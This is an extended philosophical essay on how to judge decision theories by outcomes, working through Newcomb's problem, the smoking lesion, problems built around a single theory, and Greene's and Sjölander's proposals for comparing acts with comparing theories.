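He suspects causal theorists of a similar adjustment when they say that two-boxers are the real winners because nobody can do better by leaving $1,000 behind. He points out that if some people jump off a cliff and others refuse, it would be silly to say that the refusers had an unfair advantage. But a two-boxer can agree about the cliff and still favor taking both boxes, because refusing to jump keeps people alive, while taking one box doesn't put a million dollars in it.

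The generalisation is the hardest part. Yudkowsky knew the common complaint that one-boxing is easy to argue for, but that it is hard to find a coherent theory that recommends it without giving absurd advice elsewhere. He said he had such a theory and that explaining it would take a small book. The 2008 post therefore describes a method for finding a theory but doesn't show that following it would lead to his. He summarised his theory in one sentence the next year, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, saying that an agent should choose as though she controlled the logical output of the abstract computation she is carrying out. This is close to FDT, which he and Soares later proposed. In a 2015 note to *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, he claimed that his theory and an alternative by the cryptographer Wei Dai both improve on CDT.

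As a step toward his full theory, Yudkowsky constructs an agent called Gloria. She knows exactly how a decision-determined problem works and calculates what each type of chooser can expect to get from it. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers can expect far more than two-boxers, so she takes one box.

Randy, a follower of CDT, protests that the one-boxer would be $1,000 richer if she took both boxes. She can agree with Randy about this and about what is in the box without believing, as Randy supposes she must, that her choice can change what is in it. This is because she doesn't decide by asking what her act will cause. She asks which type of chooser does best and then chooses as that type would.

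No other agent can do better than Gloria on average in the problems for which Yudkowsky designed her. This is unsurprising, because he gives her a complete list of what each type of chooser gets and tells her to pick the best entry. She has no way to choose when the payoffs depend on anything about her besides her type, or when she doesn't know how the problem works. Yudkowsky leaves open whether she is rational, so a causal theorist can accept everything he says about her and every step of the procedure before the last.

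### How this differs from the old taunt

Someone who starts from agents' winnings can't know in advance which theory those winnings will favour. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the people who get rich are those who would leave behind the $1,000 they can see, which neither EDT nor CDT recommends. A defender of EDT has to explain why these people's wealth doesn't count, as Gallow's Erica tried to do with Fred's. Yudkowsky, who starts with no theory to defend, concludes that an adequate theory will tell people to leave the money, although philosophers on both sides had thought this absurd.

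Yudkowsky writes that he would have to throw out even the laws of probability, which he currently follows, if agents who reasoned by them did systematically worse than others because of their decisions alone. He adds that "reasonable" may only describe choices that fit our current standard of reasoning. If so, the fact that a choice seems unreasonable is weak evidence against it. This does not yet show that causal theorists are wrong about Newcomb's problem. They can reply that the richest agents had better opportunities, so Yudkowsky needs some reason to attribute the agents' wealth to their choices instead.

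### Rachel, Irene and envy

His reason is a principle about envy, which he sets against a passage in James Joyce's 1999 book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*. The passage continues Joyce's story of the psychologist who pays $1 million into the accounts of people he expects to turn down $1,000. Irene turned down the $1,000 and is rich, while Rachel, who follows CDT, took it and is not rich.

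Irene asks Rachel why she isn't rich. Rachel answers that she isn't the kind of person the psychologist expects to refuse the $1,000. She knew that she was the type who takes the money and that the psychologist knew it too, so she had good reason to think the million was not in her account. She could get at most $1,000 whatever she did, so the only reasonable thing was to take it.

Irene then asks whether Rachel wishes she were the type to refuse the money. Joyce thinks Rachel should admit that it would have been better for her to be a refuser, since being like Irene would have made her rich. He notes that people tend to think a causal theorist must deny this, which would be absurd. Irene takes Rachel's admission to mean that taking the money was not so smart after all, but Joyce denies that this follows. Rachel can wish she were a refuser and still think that people of either type should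 take the $1,000, because she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice". Like Gibbard and Harper, he thinks the one-boxer simply had more money in front of her.

Some people accept that the reasonable choice predictably loses in cases like this. Joyce instead defends Rachel by arguing that she did the best she could with what was available to her.

Yudkowsky replies that a rational person never ends up envying someone else's "mere choices". She might envy another person's genes, if a predictor rewarded genes, or a naturally happier temperament. But the psychologist would have paid Irene for refusing the money whether she refused because of an elaborate theory or a superstition. Yudkowsky concludes that Rachel envies Irene only for a choice that Rachel could have made too, and his advice is to "just do the act you envy."

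In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky returns to the passage and argues that when Rachel wishes she were like Irene, she wishes only to belong to the class of people who refuse, not to have Irene's upbringing or even her way of thinking. He thinks Joyce treats Rachel like a person with the abscess gene who envies someone without it. The gene raises a carrier's risk whatever she decides about gum, but the psychologist's payment depended on what he expected Rachel to decide.

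Rachel can accept the principle and still deny that it applies to her. If she could swap only her choice with Irene's on Monday, she would refuse the $1,000 with an empty account and leave with nothing, so she has no reason to envy Irene's choice. She envies the balance in Irene's account. Yudkowsky doesn't think she can separate the two, because the psychologist looked only at which choice each woman would make. They disagree about what counts as a "mere choice", which the principle doesn't settle.

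Joyce is right only if the million counts as part of Irene's circumstances, even though the psychologist paid it because he foresaw her choice. Yudkowsky's view requires treating a payment as part of her choice when it depends on nothing about her except what she will choose, even if it reached her account the previous Friday.

Rachel's type must also be up to her on Monday. She says she already knows that she takes the money, and she reasons from this as if it were a fact like her height. But if she settles it only by choosing, she can't simply assume it while she is still deciding.

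Yudkowsky also asks whether a two-boxer would spend an extra hour thinking if she were sure she would convince herself to take one box. He finds it odd to wish for an argument because of what one would gain by believing it. Someone who wanted to spend the hour would be in an odd position, but a consistent follower of CDT wouldn't want to, because once the predictor has left, she expects the hour to cost her $1,000.

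Yudkowsky admits that the post is not "a knockdown criticism" of CDT, which he thought would take a book or a PhD thesis. In the longer work two years later, he claims that a follower of CDT who faces a decision-determined problem like Newcomb's will wish she were Gloria, which is much what Rachel has already said about Irene. He still doesn't claim to have shown that CDT is irrational.

### Winning decisions and winning types of agent

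A two-boxer can make Rachel's point without mentioning envy. *Why one-box?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, consists mainly of an imaginary dialogue between a confident one-boxer and a narrator who sympathises with both sides. The narrator's two-boxer concedes a great deal. She agrees that rationality is about winning, and that winning means ending up with the most utility. She agrees that one-boxers are the best type of agent to be, and that for predictions not yet made, the rational theory to follow is one that one-boxes. But she gives a decision credit only for the winnings it causes. Irene's million came from the type of person she was when the psychologist made his forecast, and her decision on Monday cost her $1,000. (The philosopher Richard Chappell has pressed a related distinction against Yudkowsky, between a disposition worth having and a rational act.)

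The complaint that Newcomb's problem is unfair then means only that the winning type of agent doesn't make the winning decision. The narrator of *Why one-box?* doesn't find this surprising, since the payoff depends on more than the decision.

The one-boxer objects that counting only causal consequences is arbitrary. If Irene's way of deciding leads her to refuse, it follows logically that an accurate model of her would refuse too, and the one-boxer says the two-boxer ignores this. The narrator answers that people make decisions to bring about good results, not to derive them. He suspects that both sides are now just appealing to intuition, and he can see why each intuition is compelling.

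Some readers who commented on *Why one-box?* tried to break the tie by asking where decisions come from. One complained that two-boxers treat a decision as if it could "fall out of the sky uncaused", when people can only decide in ways that fit their type. The narrator replied that two-boxers can accept that decisions have causes. To work out a decision's effects, they imagine changing it while keeping everything earlier the same. That is a sensible way to identify effects, but the commenter objects to using it for deliberation. It asks the agent to consider two-boxing after the predictor has predicted that she wouldn't, which she knows hardly ever happens.

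Yudkowsky and the commenters also raised the stakes. In Yudkowsky's version, your daughter has a disease that is 90% fatal. The clear box holds a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and the opaque box may hold one with a 95% chance. He asks whether you would still care about being reasonable. If the predictor is right 90% of the time and the serums work independently of each other, the treatment would cure about 86% of the one-boxers' daughters and 28% of the two-boxers'.

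These figures are hard to ignore, but a two-boxer can care just as much about her daughter. Taking both serums raises the chance of a cure from 95% to 96% if the opaque box is full, and from zero to 20% if it is empty. The narrator of *Why one-box?* says that if the child dies, it is because of the type of person her parent was when the predictor looked, which the parent can no longer change.

The narrator also wondered whether the two sides were just using the word "decision" differently. One reader answered that they disagreed about more than the word, because two-boxers think someone who actually faced the boxes should take both.

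## Which problems are a fair test of a decision theory

Yudkowsky's procedure begins with a set of decision problems, and whoever chooses the set can determine which theory wins. *How can we compare decision theories?*, a discussion on LessWrong, opens with a way to make any theory lose. A predictor lets the agent take one of two envelopes. The right-hand envelope holds $1,000. The left-hand one holds $1 billion if the agent chooses by a theory other than A, and nothing if she chooses by A. Followers of A can get at most $1,000, and A can be any theory, including the correct one.

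The philosopher Richard Chappell, who distinguishes useful dispositions from rational acts, imagines a demon who tortures rational people. Irrational people have far better lives in the demon's world, but hardly anyone would infer that they choose well. If rational agents are simply those who do best, then the people who escape torture are rational, and the demon should have tortured them. Judging rationality by outcomes therefore gives no stable answer here, so supporters of this method need a reason to exclude such cases.

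They might say that the predictor should look only at what people choose. The LessWrong post has a second construction that seems to meet this demand. If theories A and B really differ, their followers must choose differently in some problem. The predictor simulates the agent in that problem and puts $1 million in the left envelope if she chooses as B recommends. The right envelope again holds $1,000. The reward now depends on a choice, and A's followers still do worse.

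The post concludes that one theory can be better than another only for a certain class of problems. It compares this to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose again and again whether to cooperate or defect, and no strategy is best against every opponent. The best response to an opponent who always defects is never to cooperate. But a strategy that opens by defecting does worse than it could against an opponent who cooperates until the first defection and never again.

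### Paying for a choice or for a theory

Supporters of judging decision theories by outcomes have described fair test problems in three slightly different ways. Yudkowsky asks for decision-determined problems, in which payoffs depend only on what the agent chooses or would choose. Greene asks for "theory-extensional" problems, in which the conditions for reward or punishment make no essential reference to the agent's decision theory. He compares problems that fail this test to a trial of a flu treatment in which someone poisons all the patients who receive it and nobody else. The placebo group does better, but this is no evidence against the treatment. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem unfair if it directly rewards or punishes agents for their decision procedures, but consider it fair to reward or punish them for predictions about their actions. They reason that an agent might have no control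 over which procedure she uses, but that this is very different from having no control over what she does.

Their test example is an agent who always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet. This is a terrible rule, but its followers would do well if a predictor rewarded exactly the people who follow it. All three conditions exclude that game. If the same agent meets Newcomb's predictor and her options are "leave the $1,000" and "take the $1,000", she leaves it and will probably get the million. All three conditions allow this game, because the predictor would pay anyone it expected to leave the money, for whatever reason. A fair problem can therefore still reward a bad theory. The same rule would make her accept a harmful offer if her options were "accept" and "decline".

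The conditions sometimes classify the same problem differently. In the smoking lesion problem, an agent's health depends on a gene, not on her choices or predictions of them. Yudkowsky's condition, read strictly, excludes this problem, as it does his own example of chewing gum and abscesses. Greene's condition includes it, since the gene harms its carriers whatever theory they follow. Yudkowsky and Soares need a standard of fairness broad enough to include the problem, because they cite EDT's poor results in it as independent evidence that EDT is irrational.

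### The charge that the predictor rewards irrationality

Many two-boxers think Newcomb's problem is an unfair test, like the alphabetical chooser's lucky game. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the argument for this view to Joyce and reconstruct it by analogy with the smoking lesion problem. An agent who gives up smoking in that problem is plainly irrational, since she can't affect whether she has the lesion. A one-boxer can't affect what is in the box either. If one-boxing is irrational for the same reason, then the predictor rewards irrationality, and we shouldn't think less of two-boxers for being poor.

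Yudkowsky and Soares accept this as a reasonable criticism of someone who one-boxes and also refuses to smoke. They object to using it against a new theory whose followers one-box and smoke. We know the alphabetical rule is bad because it gives absurd advice in most other problems, so we can attribute its occasional successes to luck. A critic who says the same of FDT needs other evidence that FDT is a bad theory. Otherwise she is assuming the point in dispute, that one-boxing is irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that it is, writing that Newcomb's problem "doesn't punish rational agents; it punishes two-boxers."

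Greene thinks the charge that the predictor rewards irrationality is false if taken literally. The predictor puts the million in the box when it expects one-boxing. A predictor that really rewarded irrationality would presumably also reward other irrational acts, such as burning one's savings. Readers sometimes attribute the literal charge to Gibbard and Harper, and to Lewis, but Greene reads them as making the weaker claim that the predictor rewards a choice it foresees, and that this choice happens to be irrational. He adds that two-boxers who judge acts by their effects should accept that rational agents end up poorer in this problem, and stop blaming the predictor to soften the result.

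On Greene's reading, the two-boxer has conceded less than it may seem. A tax on umbrellas falls mainly on cautious people, even if it isn't meant to target caution. In the same way, a predictor that responds only to one-boxing will leave rational people poor if rationality requires two-boxing. The fairness conditions show that the predictor isn't singling out a theory, but not that the people it pays are the rational ones. A two-boxer can therefore accept all of these conditions and still think that wealth is a bad measure of rationality in this problem.

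### Choices that the agent never has to make

The words "or would choose" in Yudkowsky's condition allow payoffs to depend on what an agent would do in a situation that never arises. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives an example in which this matters a great deal. An artificial agent has grown rich by trading stocks. A researcher who can predict its behaviour perfectly has written a virus that, once released, will cost the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million within a day. He will release the virus only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay.

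Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An agent that would refuse never receives the demand and loses nothing, entirely because of what it would do in a situation it never faces.

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent should choose a policy, which is a rule that assigns an act to everything it might observe, and then follow it whatever it observes. They argue that whenever choosing a policy and choosing an act after an observation lead to different behaviour, agents who choose policies do better. An agent who chooses policies can always adopt the policy of doing whatever looks best after each observation, but an agent who decides only after observing can't adopt every policy. Choosing policies is one of the two main ideas in updateless decision theory (UDT), which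 Wei Dai proposed in 2009, and the other is the central idea of FDT.

This argument compares agents by what they can expect before they observe anything, as Soares and Fallenstein think we should. A causal theorist will say that an agent who has just seen the virus has a new problem and should solve that one. The right policy also depends on which blackmailers the agent expects. Suppose a spiteful researcher releases his virus only against agents that would refuse to pay. Agents that would pay are then safe, and those that would refuse lose $150 million. This game is just as decision-determined as the first. An agent can choose its policy accordingly if it knows which researcher it is dealing with, but otherwise it has to guess.

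Readers of *How can we compare decision theories?* found the same difficulty in the second envelope game, where the agent's payoff depends on what she does in an earlier problem. One of them simplified it to a game in which a predictor asks whether you prefer red or blue, and pays you a million dollars if you name the colour it likes. Your best answer depends on how likely you are to meet predictors who like red. This reader thought it a serious flaw in UDT that its advice about one problem depends on the chances of meeting others, and wanted a theory that needed only a description of the problem at hand. He recognised that followers of such a theory would probably win in the earlier problem and lose with the envelopes. Another reader attributed any money the agent later loses because of her earlier choice to her ignorance rather than to a flaw in any theory, since the simulated agent knows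 nothing about the envelopes when she makes that choice.

One way to exclude the envelope game is to count only choices made within the same problem. *Problematic Problems for TDT*, another LessWrong post, does this by requiring that the reward be independent of the agent's choices in any other problem. This test depends on where one problem ends and the next begins. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, an agent who finds the second box empty has lost the million because of what she would have done had she found it full. Supporters of FDT treat finding the box empty and finding it full as parts of a single problem, so they count the case as fair. Followers of EDT treat them as two different choices, as Gallow's Erica did when she compared herself with Fred.

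Each side can therefore define fairness to suit its own theory. An evidential theorist could allow payoffs to depend only on what agents do given what they have actually seen. Newcomb's problem would then count as fair, but the transparent version, in which her theory does badly, would not. A causal theorist could go further and allow payoffs to depend only on what an act causes. The main theories would then recommend the same act in almost all the remaining problems. Yudkowsky forbade theorists to adjust their measure of success to rescue a favourite rule, and they ought not to adjust the set of problems for that purpose either.

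### Problems built around a single theory

*Problematic Problems for TDT* presents two games that seem fair but that followers of Yudkowsky's own theory, timeless decision theory (TDT), lose. In the first game, the predictor sets out the usual two boxes and announces that, before the agent arrived, it simulated a follower of TDT in this same problem. It put $1 million in the opaque box if the simulated agent took only that box, and left it empty if she took both. Every agent finds the boxes filled the same way.

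A follower of TDT knows that the simulated agent reasons exactly as she does. If she takes both boxes, so did the simulated agent, and she gets $1,000. She therefore takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A follower of CDT or EDT can work out that the simulated agent took one box, so the million must be there. She takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. If the predictor puts almost $1 million in the clear box, she can win nearly twice as much as the follower of TDT.

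This game seems to satisfy all three conditions. The predictor doesn't examine the person in the room. Its announcement mentions a theory, but her payment depends only on which boxes she takes. In one way the game is fairer than Newcomb's problem, because a one-boxer and a two-boxer have the same money in front of them. So the follower of TDT can't say she won less because she had less to choose from, which is how Joyce explains Rachel's smaller winnings.

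Several readers still thought the predictor's rules contained a hidden penalty for using TDT. One pointed out that a follower of TDT can't tell whether she is the simulated agent, while everyone else knows they aren't. She lacks this information because of the theory she follows, whatever she decides. If a contest is fair only when both agents have the same information, this one is unfair. A critic replied that Yudkowsky's definition of fairness doesn't cover that kind of unfairness.

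Another reader imagined a slightly altered version of TDT. Its follower would notice that she differs from the simulated agent, perhaps only by an irrelevant comment in her source code, and could take both boxes without implying that the simulated agent did the same. But a predictor could simulate the altered version instead, so every version loses some game of this kind. Agents who distinguish themselves from near copies might also stop cooperating with them in the prisoner's dilemma, and so lose one of TDT's supposed advantages. One participant in the discussion said that the best suggestion TDT's defenders had come up with was to change the definition of fairness so that these games no longer counted.

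A further variation gives the two theories equal treatment. The predictor tosses a fair coin and simulates a follower of CDT if it lands heads and a follower of TDT if it lands tails. As before, it fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes one box. The TDT follower takes one box and finds the million half the time, so she averages $500,000. The CDT follower takes both and averages $501,000. (The reader who proposed the game gave her average as $500,500, which is a slip.)

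The CDT follower ends up $1,000 ahead, but her theory doesn't look good in this game. If CDT recommended one-boxing, the simulated agents would take one box after heads as well as after tails, and its followers would get $1,000,000 every time. If TDT recommended two-boxing, both agents would get only $1,000. Whatever the other theory recommends, a theory's followers get $499,000 more on average if it recommends one-boxing than if it recommends two-boxing. One reader said that the CDT follower makes a stupid mistake that hurts her rival more than it hurts her.

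The reader who proposed the coin toss took it to show that the best an agent can do sometimes differs from the best anyone can do. People who judge theories by outcomes usually treat these as the same. Lewis's one-boxers compare themselves with other people in the same game, and by that comparison CDT wins in this case. TDT wins if we instead ask whether each theory's followers could have done better with different advice. A supporter of TDT can choose the second comparison, but can then no longer argue simply from who ends up richest.

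In the second game in *Problematic Problems for TDT*, the agent may take one of ten numbered boxes, one of which holds $1 million. The predictor has put the money in the box that a follower of TDT is least likely to take, using the lowest number if several boxes tie. A TDT follower does best by choosing at random, which gives her a 10% chance of getting the money. The boxes then all tie, so everyone else can work out that the money is in box 1. Adding more boxes can make the TDT follower's chance arbitrarily small.

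A theorem in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) shows that such a game can be built without reference to any particular decision theory. An observer who is unsure which of *n* boxes a player will take has a probability for each. These probabilities add up to one, so at least one is no higher than 1/*n*, and a predictor who knows them can make the first such box the best one. By the observer's estimate, the player then has at least a 1 − 1/*n* chance of taking a worse box, which is at least 90% with ten boxes. Nobody with imperfect knowledge can guarantee the choice that would turn out best, so a decision theory should not be required to do so. A more reasonable requirement is that no rival theory does better.

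### Whether any theory does best on every fair problem

A theory dominates its rivals over a class of problems if its followers do at least as well as anyone else in every problem in the class. If one theory dominated over all fair problems, it would be the clear winner when theories are judged by outcomes. Skalse (2021) argues in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* that no theory can dominate over all fair problems.

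Take any theory X. An agent must choose between a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. Whoever prepared the boxes left the opaque one empty if X permits taking it, and otherwise put $2,000 inside. The agent knows this. There are three possibilities:

- If X recommends the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, and a rival theory that recommends the opaque box gets its followers $2,000.
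- If X recommends the opaque box, its followers get nothing, and a rival that recommends the transparent box gets its followers $1,000.
- If X permits either, the opaque box is empty. A rival that always recommends the transparent box does at least as well as X, and better whenever X's follower takes the opaque one.

The problem only requires working out what theory X recommends, which must be possible if anyone is to follow X. Nobody has to predict the agent or know which theory she follows. Skalse notes that a causal theorist can't complain about unequal opportunities, because every agent faces the same two boxes with the same contents.

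Skalse considers three replies. One is that the game is unfair. But it is hard to find a principle that excludes it, because anyone could make the winning choice and the game doesn't pay people according to their theory.

One could also deny that the followers of X and its rival face the same problem. If they know which theories they follow, they have different expectations about what they will do, and so different probabilities for what each choice would indicate. Skalse distinguishes three ways in which agents can be in the same situation: the same acts have the same consequences (the situations are physically the same), the agents observe the same things, or they assign the same probability to every proposition. The followers of X and its rival are in the same situation in the first two ways but not the third. If we require the third, the counterexample fails, but so does the usual comparison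 in Newcomb's problem whenever the players can predict their own choices. Weatherson raised the same difficulty for Ahmed's reply to Wells.

The remaining reply is that X is right to recommend the transparent box, even though others do better, because its followers would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. TDT's supporters could give the same defence in the coin-toss game. Skalse thinks this reply may be satisfactory but sees a difficulty, because we would presumably not want to say that the rival's follower makes a mistake by taking the $2,000. The rational choice would then depend on which theory one already follows, and Skalse suspects that this amounts to saying that the two agents face different problems.

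The argument applies to UDT too. If X is UDT, its follower considers both policies, sees that taking the opaque box would mean it was empty, and takes the $1,000, while a rival gets $2,000. Soares and Fallenstein's argument for choosing policies doesn't help, because the agents in Skalse's game observe nothing that would make choosing a policy different from choosing an act.

Soares and Fallenstein themselves describe a simpler game in which a follower of UDT does badly. She and a human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise they get nothing. The human has heard that she is an excellent predictor, so he writes 9 and trusts her to foresee it. She does, and writes 1, her best reply. If he had known that she would write 5 whatever he did, he would have done best to write 5 too, and she would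 have made $5. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that being a better predictor can make an agent poorer.

They also concede that nobody had yet found a satisfactory way to state UDT precisely. One version searches for mathematical proofs about what would follow if the agent adopted each policy. Given a simple program that can only output "Low", it may prove that the program doesn't output "Medium". Anything follows from a contradiction, so it can then prove that outputting "Medium" would lead to the best possible result. Until someone solves such difficulties, any claim that UDT does best over a whole class of problems will be hard to check.

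Greene, who wants to test decision theories by thought experiment, suspects that no theory is best in every appropriate test. He doesn't think this is fatal, since no act is best in every situation either. One theory can still be a better guide than another for the problems under study. Such a limited comparison is enough for medicines, which doctors prescribe for particular diseases, but Yudkowsky wanted a general theory that would also cover problems outside the original set.

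Some readers of *How can we compare decision theories?* proposed weighting problems by how likely an agent is to meet them. A theory could then be the best one to follow overall even though it loses in some problems, just as one move in rock, paper, scissors may have the best expected result against a particular opponent even though no move beats every other. With a 90% accurate predictor, a follower of TDT, who one-boxes, averages $799,000 more than a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem, but she gets $1,000 less than her rivals in the first of the problematic problems. She would still be richer on average unless she met that problem at least 799 times as often as Newcomb's. But if its clear box held nearly $1 million, she would be poorer on average even if she met the two problems equally often.

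The readers disagreed about where the weights should come from. One wanted the theory that does best given the true chances of different futures, and said that unrealistic examples didn't interest him because they are so easy to make up. Another answered that there are no true chances, only probabilities that depend on what someone knows and change as she learns more. A third thought that the choice of theory might depend on whether one expects to meet anything like Newcomb's predictor, and that it could be worth accepting poor results there in return for better ones in more common problems. Someone replied that people meet imperfect predictors all the time, because others treat them according to what they seem likely to do.

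## Comparing acts or comparing theories

People who agree on a set of fair problems must still decide what to change between runs of a problem. An experimenter could change only what the agent does, or change the theory the agent uses to decide. Greene, who gives the fullest defence of judging decision theories by outcomes, thinks the disagreement about Newcomb's problem is mostly about which of these to change.

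Instead of starting from axioms, Greene would first find out which theories get good results, and only then look for the principles behind them.

### Schelling's rule

He takes the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. In a puzzle from *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960), two people who can't communicate each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if their answers match. Nothing in standard game theory distinguishes the two answers, so players who rely on it can only pick at random, which wins half the time. Of the 42 people whose answers Schelling reports, 36 chose heads, so two people drawn at random from that group would match about 75% of the time. Schelling called an answer that people expect each other to choose, such as heads, a focal point.

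Greene quotes Schelling's remark that rational players know they need some rule to do better than chance, and that the most successful rule they can find is therefore rational, "whatever its rationalization." The remark comes from a footnote about two bargainers dividing $100. They can split it to the nearest cent in 9,999 ways, and both must come to expect the same split. Schelling thought any clue would do if each could count on the other to follow it, even a sign on a blackboard that gave one of them $80 and the other $20.

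Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, calls this a pragmatic conception of rationality. Following a focal point benefits each player, given what other people actually do, and the benefit grows as more people do it. Sugden also cites Schelling's demand that people who follow a theory of rational play should do at least as well as people without one. The advice to pick heads or tails at random fails this test.

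Schelling's coordination example supports one-boxing less than this suggests. A player who expects her partner to say heads does best by saying heads too, so the successful rule recommends the successful act. In Newcomb's problem, the rule that makes people rich requires them to leave $1,000 behind. A causal theorist can therefore accept everything Schelling says about coordination and still take both boxes.

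### Decision theory as a drug trial

A pharmacist testing a drug gives it to some patients and not to others, keeps everything else the same, and records what happens to their health. In Greene's version of the trial, an act or a decision theory takes the place of the drug, and how far the agent gets what she values takes the place of health. The decision theorist accepts the agent's goals as they are, just as the pharmacist doesn't decide what counts as a disease or a cure. He runs the trials in his head because he wants to know how theories would do in any possible world, and because the results follow from the description of the problem.

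Greene thinks that the main obstacle to this approach is that decision theorists usually define a problem by what the agent believes. Nozick's description, for instance, tells us only that the agent has great confidence in the predictor. This says nothing about how much money anyone would make, because the confidence might be misplaced. Greene deals with the difficulty in three steps:

1. Describe the agent's beliefs in as much detail as the decision requires, including her probabilities and her views about what causes what.
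2. Construct an idealised case in which those beliefs are accurate.
3. Work out the average results of different decisions, or of different kinds of decision maker.

The idealised case for Nozick's agent contains a predictor that really does have a high chance of being right, both about people who one-box and about people who two-box. Greene points out that philosophers already tacitly rely on such a case whenever they claim that one-boxers tend to end up richer.

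The second step prevents false beliefs from distorting the test, since nobody would reject a flu treatment because it failed to cure people who only thought they had the flu. For similar reasons, Greene assumes the agents have unlimited time and ability to calculate, and he excludes problems that reward or punish people for the theory they follow. He leaves open whether every decision problem has an idealised case of this kind. If some don't, he thinks we can still use the method on the rest, just as we can use known probabilities even though we must make some decisions without them.

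### Changing the act and changing the theory

In a trial of acts, the experimenter holds fixed everything that the act can't influence. In Newcomb's problem this includes the contents of the opaque box, so two-boxing earns $1,000 more than one-boxing.

A trial of theories has to start earlier, when the agent could first adopt a theory. The predictor has not yet made its forecast at that point, and the forecast will depend on which theory she adopts, so in this trial, changing her theory affects whether the million is there. Theories that recommend one-boxing therefore win, by the familiar $900,000 to $101,000.

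Both trials measure causes and effects, so Greene thinks a one-boxer doesn't need EDT's way of calculating expected utility. The one-boxer can agree with causal theorists that decision theory is about what causes good results, and add that the theory an agent follows is one of those causes.

Greene does describe a trial that an evidential theorist could use. It compares the average winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers without holding the forecast fixed. One-boxing wins in the ordinary problem, but two-boxing wins when the agent can see into both boxes. The trial measures how winnings correlate with the choice, not the choice's effect on them, but Greene expects that this will not trouble people who already deny that rational choice depends on causes.

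Comparing acts and comparing theories give different results in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is again right 90% of the time about whether the agent would leave the $1,000 on finding both boxes full. If her theory tells her to leave it, she finds the million nine times in ten and averages at least $900,000. EDT and CDT both tell her to take everything, so if she follows either one, she finds the million one time in ten and averages $101,000.

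In the smoking lesion problem, comparing acts and comparing theories give the same result. Susan, the agent in the version Greene uses, believes that neither her choice nor her decision theory influences whether she has the lesion. In the idealised case she is right, and a fixed share of people have it. If this share is 20% and, as before, smoking is worth $1,000 to her and freedom from cancer $1,000,000, people whose theory recommends smoking average $801,000, and those whose theory recommends abstaining average $800,000. Greene concludes that abstaining is irrational because Susan would give up a pleasure without protecting herself from anything. He considers this a better reason than the fact that abstaining seems wrong to most people. If her theory did influence whether she had the lesion, he would treat the case as a Newcomb problem.

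Now suppose the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born. The forecast may be just as accurate, and one-boxers may still be far richer than two-boxers. But the agent's theory can't have influenced the forecast, so Greene denies that the difference in wealth is evidence of how good her theory is. It might instead measure the success of what he calls an "agent generator", whatever process produced agents of her kind. If we hold the forecast fixed, she gets $1,000 more with a theory that recommends two-boxing than with one that recommends one-boxing.

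| | Act that does best | Theory that does best |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | One that recommends one-boxing |
| Transparent version | Take both boxes | One that recommends one-boxing |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | One that recommends smoking |
| Newcomb's problem, forecast made before the agent's birth | Take both boxes | One that recommends two-boxing, with the forecast held fixed |

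So Greene gives a theory credit only for the money it brings in, whereas Lewis's one-boxers simply asked who ends up rich. This lets him reject EDT's simple verdict on smoking without giving up one-boxing, but it also makes his verdict on Newcomb's problem depend on when the prediction was made. An agent who knows that the predictor is 90% accurate, but not when it made its prediction, can't tell from that alone whether her theory could have earned her the million.

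A trial of theories can also give an answer where a trial of acts doesn't. In Death in Damascus, the agent must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people's movements very well, is already on his way to the city where he expects to find her. When she leans towards one city, the other looks safer, so her comparison of the two acts keeps changing as she deliberates. The results for theories are stable, because nearly everyone dies whatever theory they follow. The trial therefore favours no theory unless one city is more pleasant, in which case the best theory is one that sends people there.

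Ahmed added an option to this story in which the agent can pay $1 to choose the city by flipping a coin that Death can't predict. Half of the people who pay survive, and nearly everyone who doesn't pay dies, so Greene would want a theory that recommends paying. It is less clear that a trial of acts supports paying. Going to Damascus because of the coin seems to have the same effects as going there without it, except that the agent has lost a dollar.

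None of this shows which trial measures rationality. Greene argues for testing theories on the grounds that lack of ability, false beliefs and bad luck can all keep people from their goals, but it would be odd to count rationality as another handicap. Once we have removed the other differences, the people who do best should be the rational ones. A two-boxer who thinks rationality means choosing well among one's options will not find it odd that rationality can be a handicap, because she already thinks a predictor can give good choosers poor options. Greene has to rely on an intuition about rationality to choose which results to look at, even though his method was supposed to put results before intuitions.

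### Sjölander's performance metric

Decision theorists often claim that one theory outperforms another without defining performance, as Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains. He proposes an explicit performance metric. A policy-maker is considering whether to get a whole population to follow one decision theory, perhaps through education or regulation, and wants to know which theory would make people best off on average. For a theory d, the metric is

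E(U(d))

Here U(d) is the utility an agent would get if her theory were set to d, and E is the average over the population.

To calculate it, Sjölander uses a kind of model that statisticians use to study the effects of treatments. The model has one equation for each variable, which gives its value in terms of its causes. To find out what would happen if someone changed a variable, one replaces its equation with a fixed value and recalculates everything that depends on it. For Newcomb's problem, the variables are:

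- D, the decision theory that the agent follows
- M, her beliefs about how the world works
- G, everything else that the predictor uses, such as her age, sex and education
- A, her act, which is 1 if she takes both boxes and 0 if she takes only the opaque one
- Y, the prediction, which is 1 if the predictor expects two-boxing and 0 if it expects one-boxing
- U, the money she gets

With x for the small prize and z for the large one, the agent gets

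U = xA + z(1 − Y)

The act has no effect on the prediction, which comes first, but the theory may have one. The predictor might, for instance, observe eye movements, body language or brain activity that differ between followers of different theories. If the policy-maker sets everyone's theory to d, the average payoff is

E(U(d)) = x × P(A(d) = 1) + z × (1 − P(Y(d) = 1))

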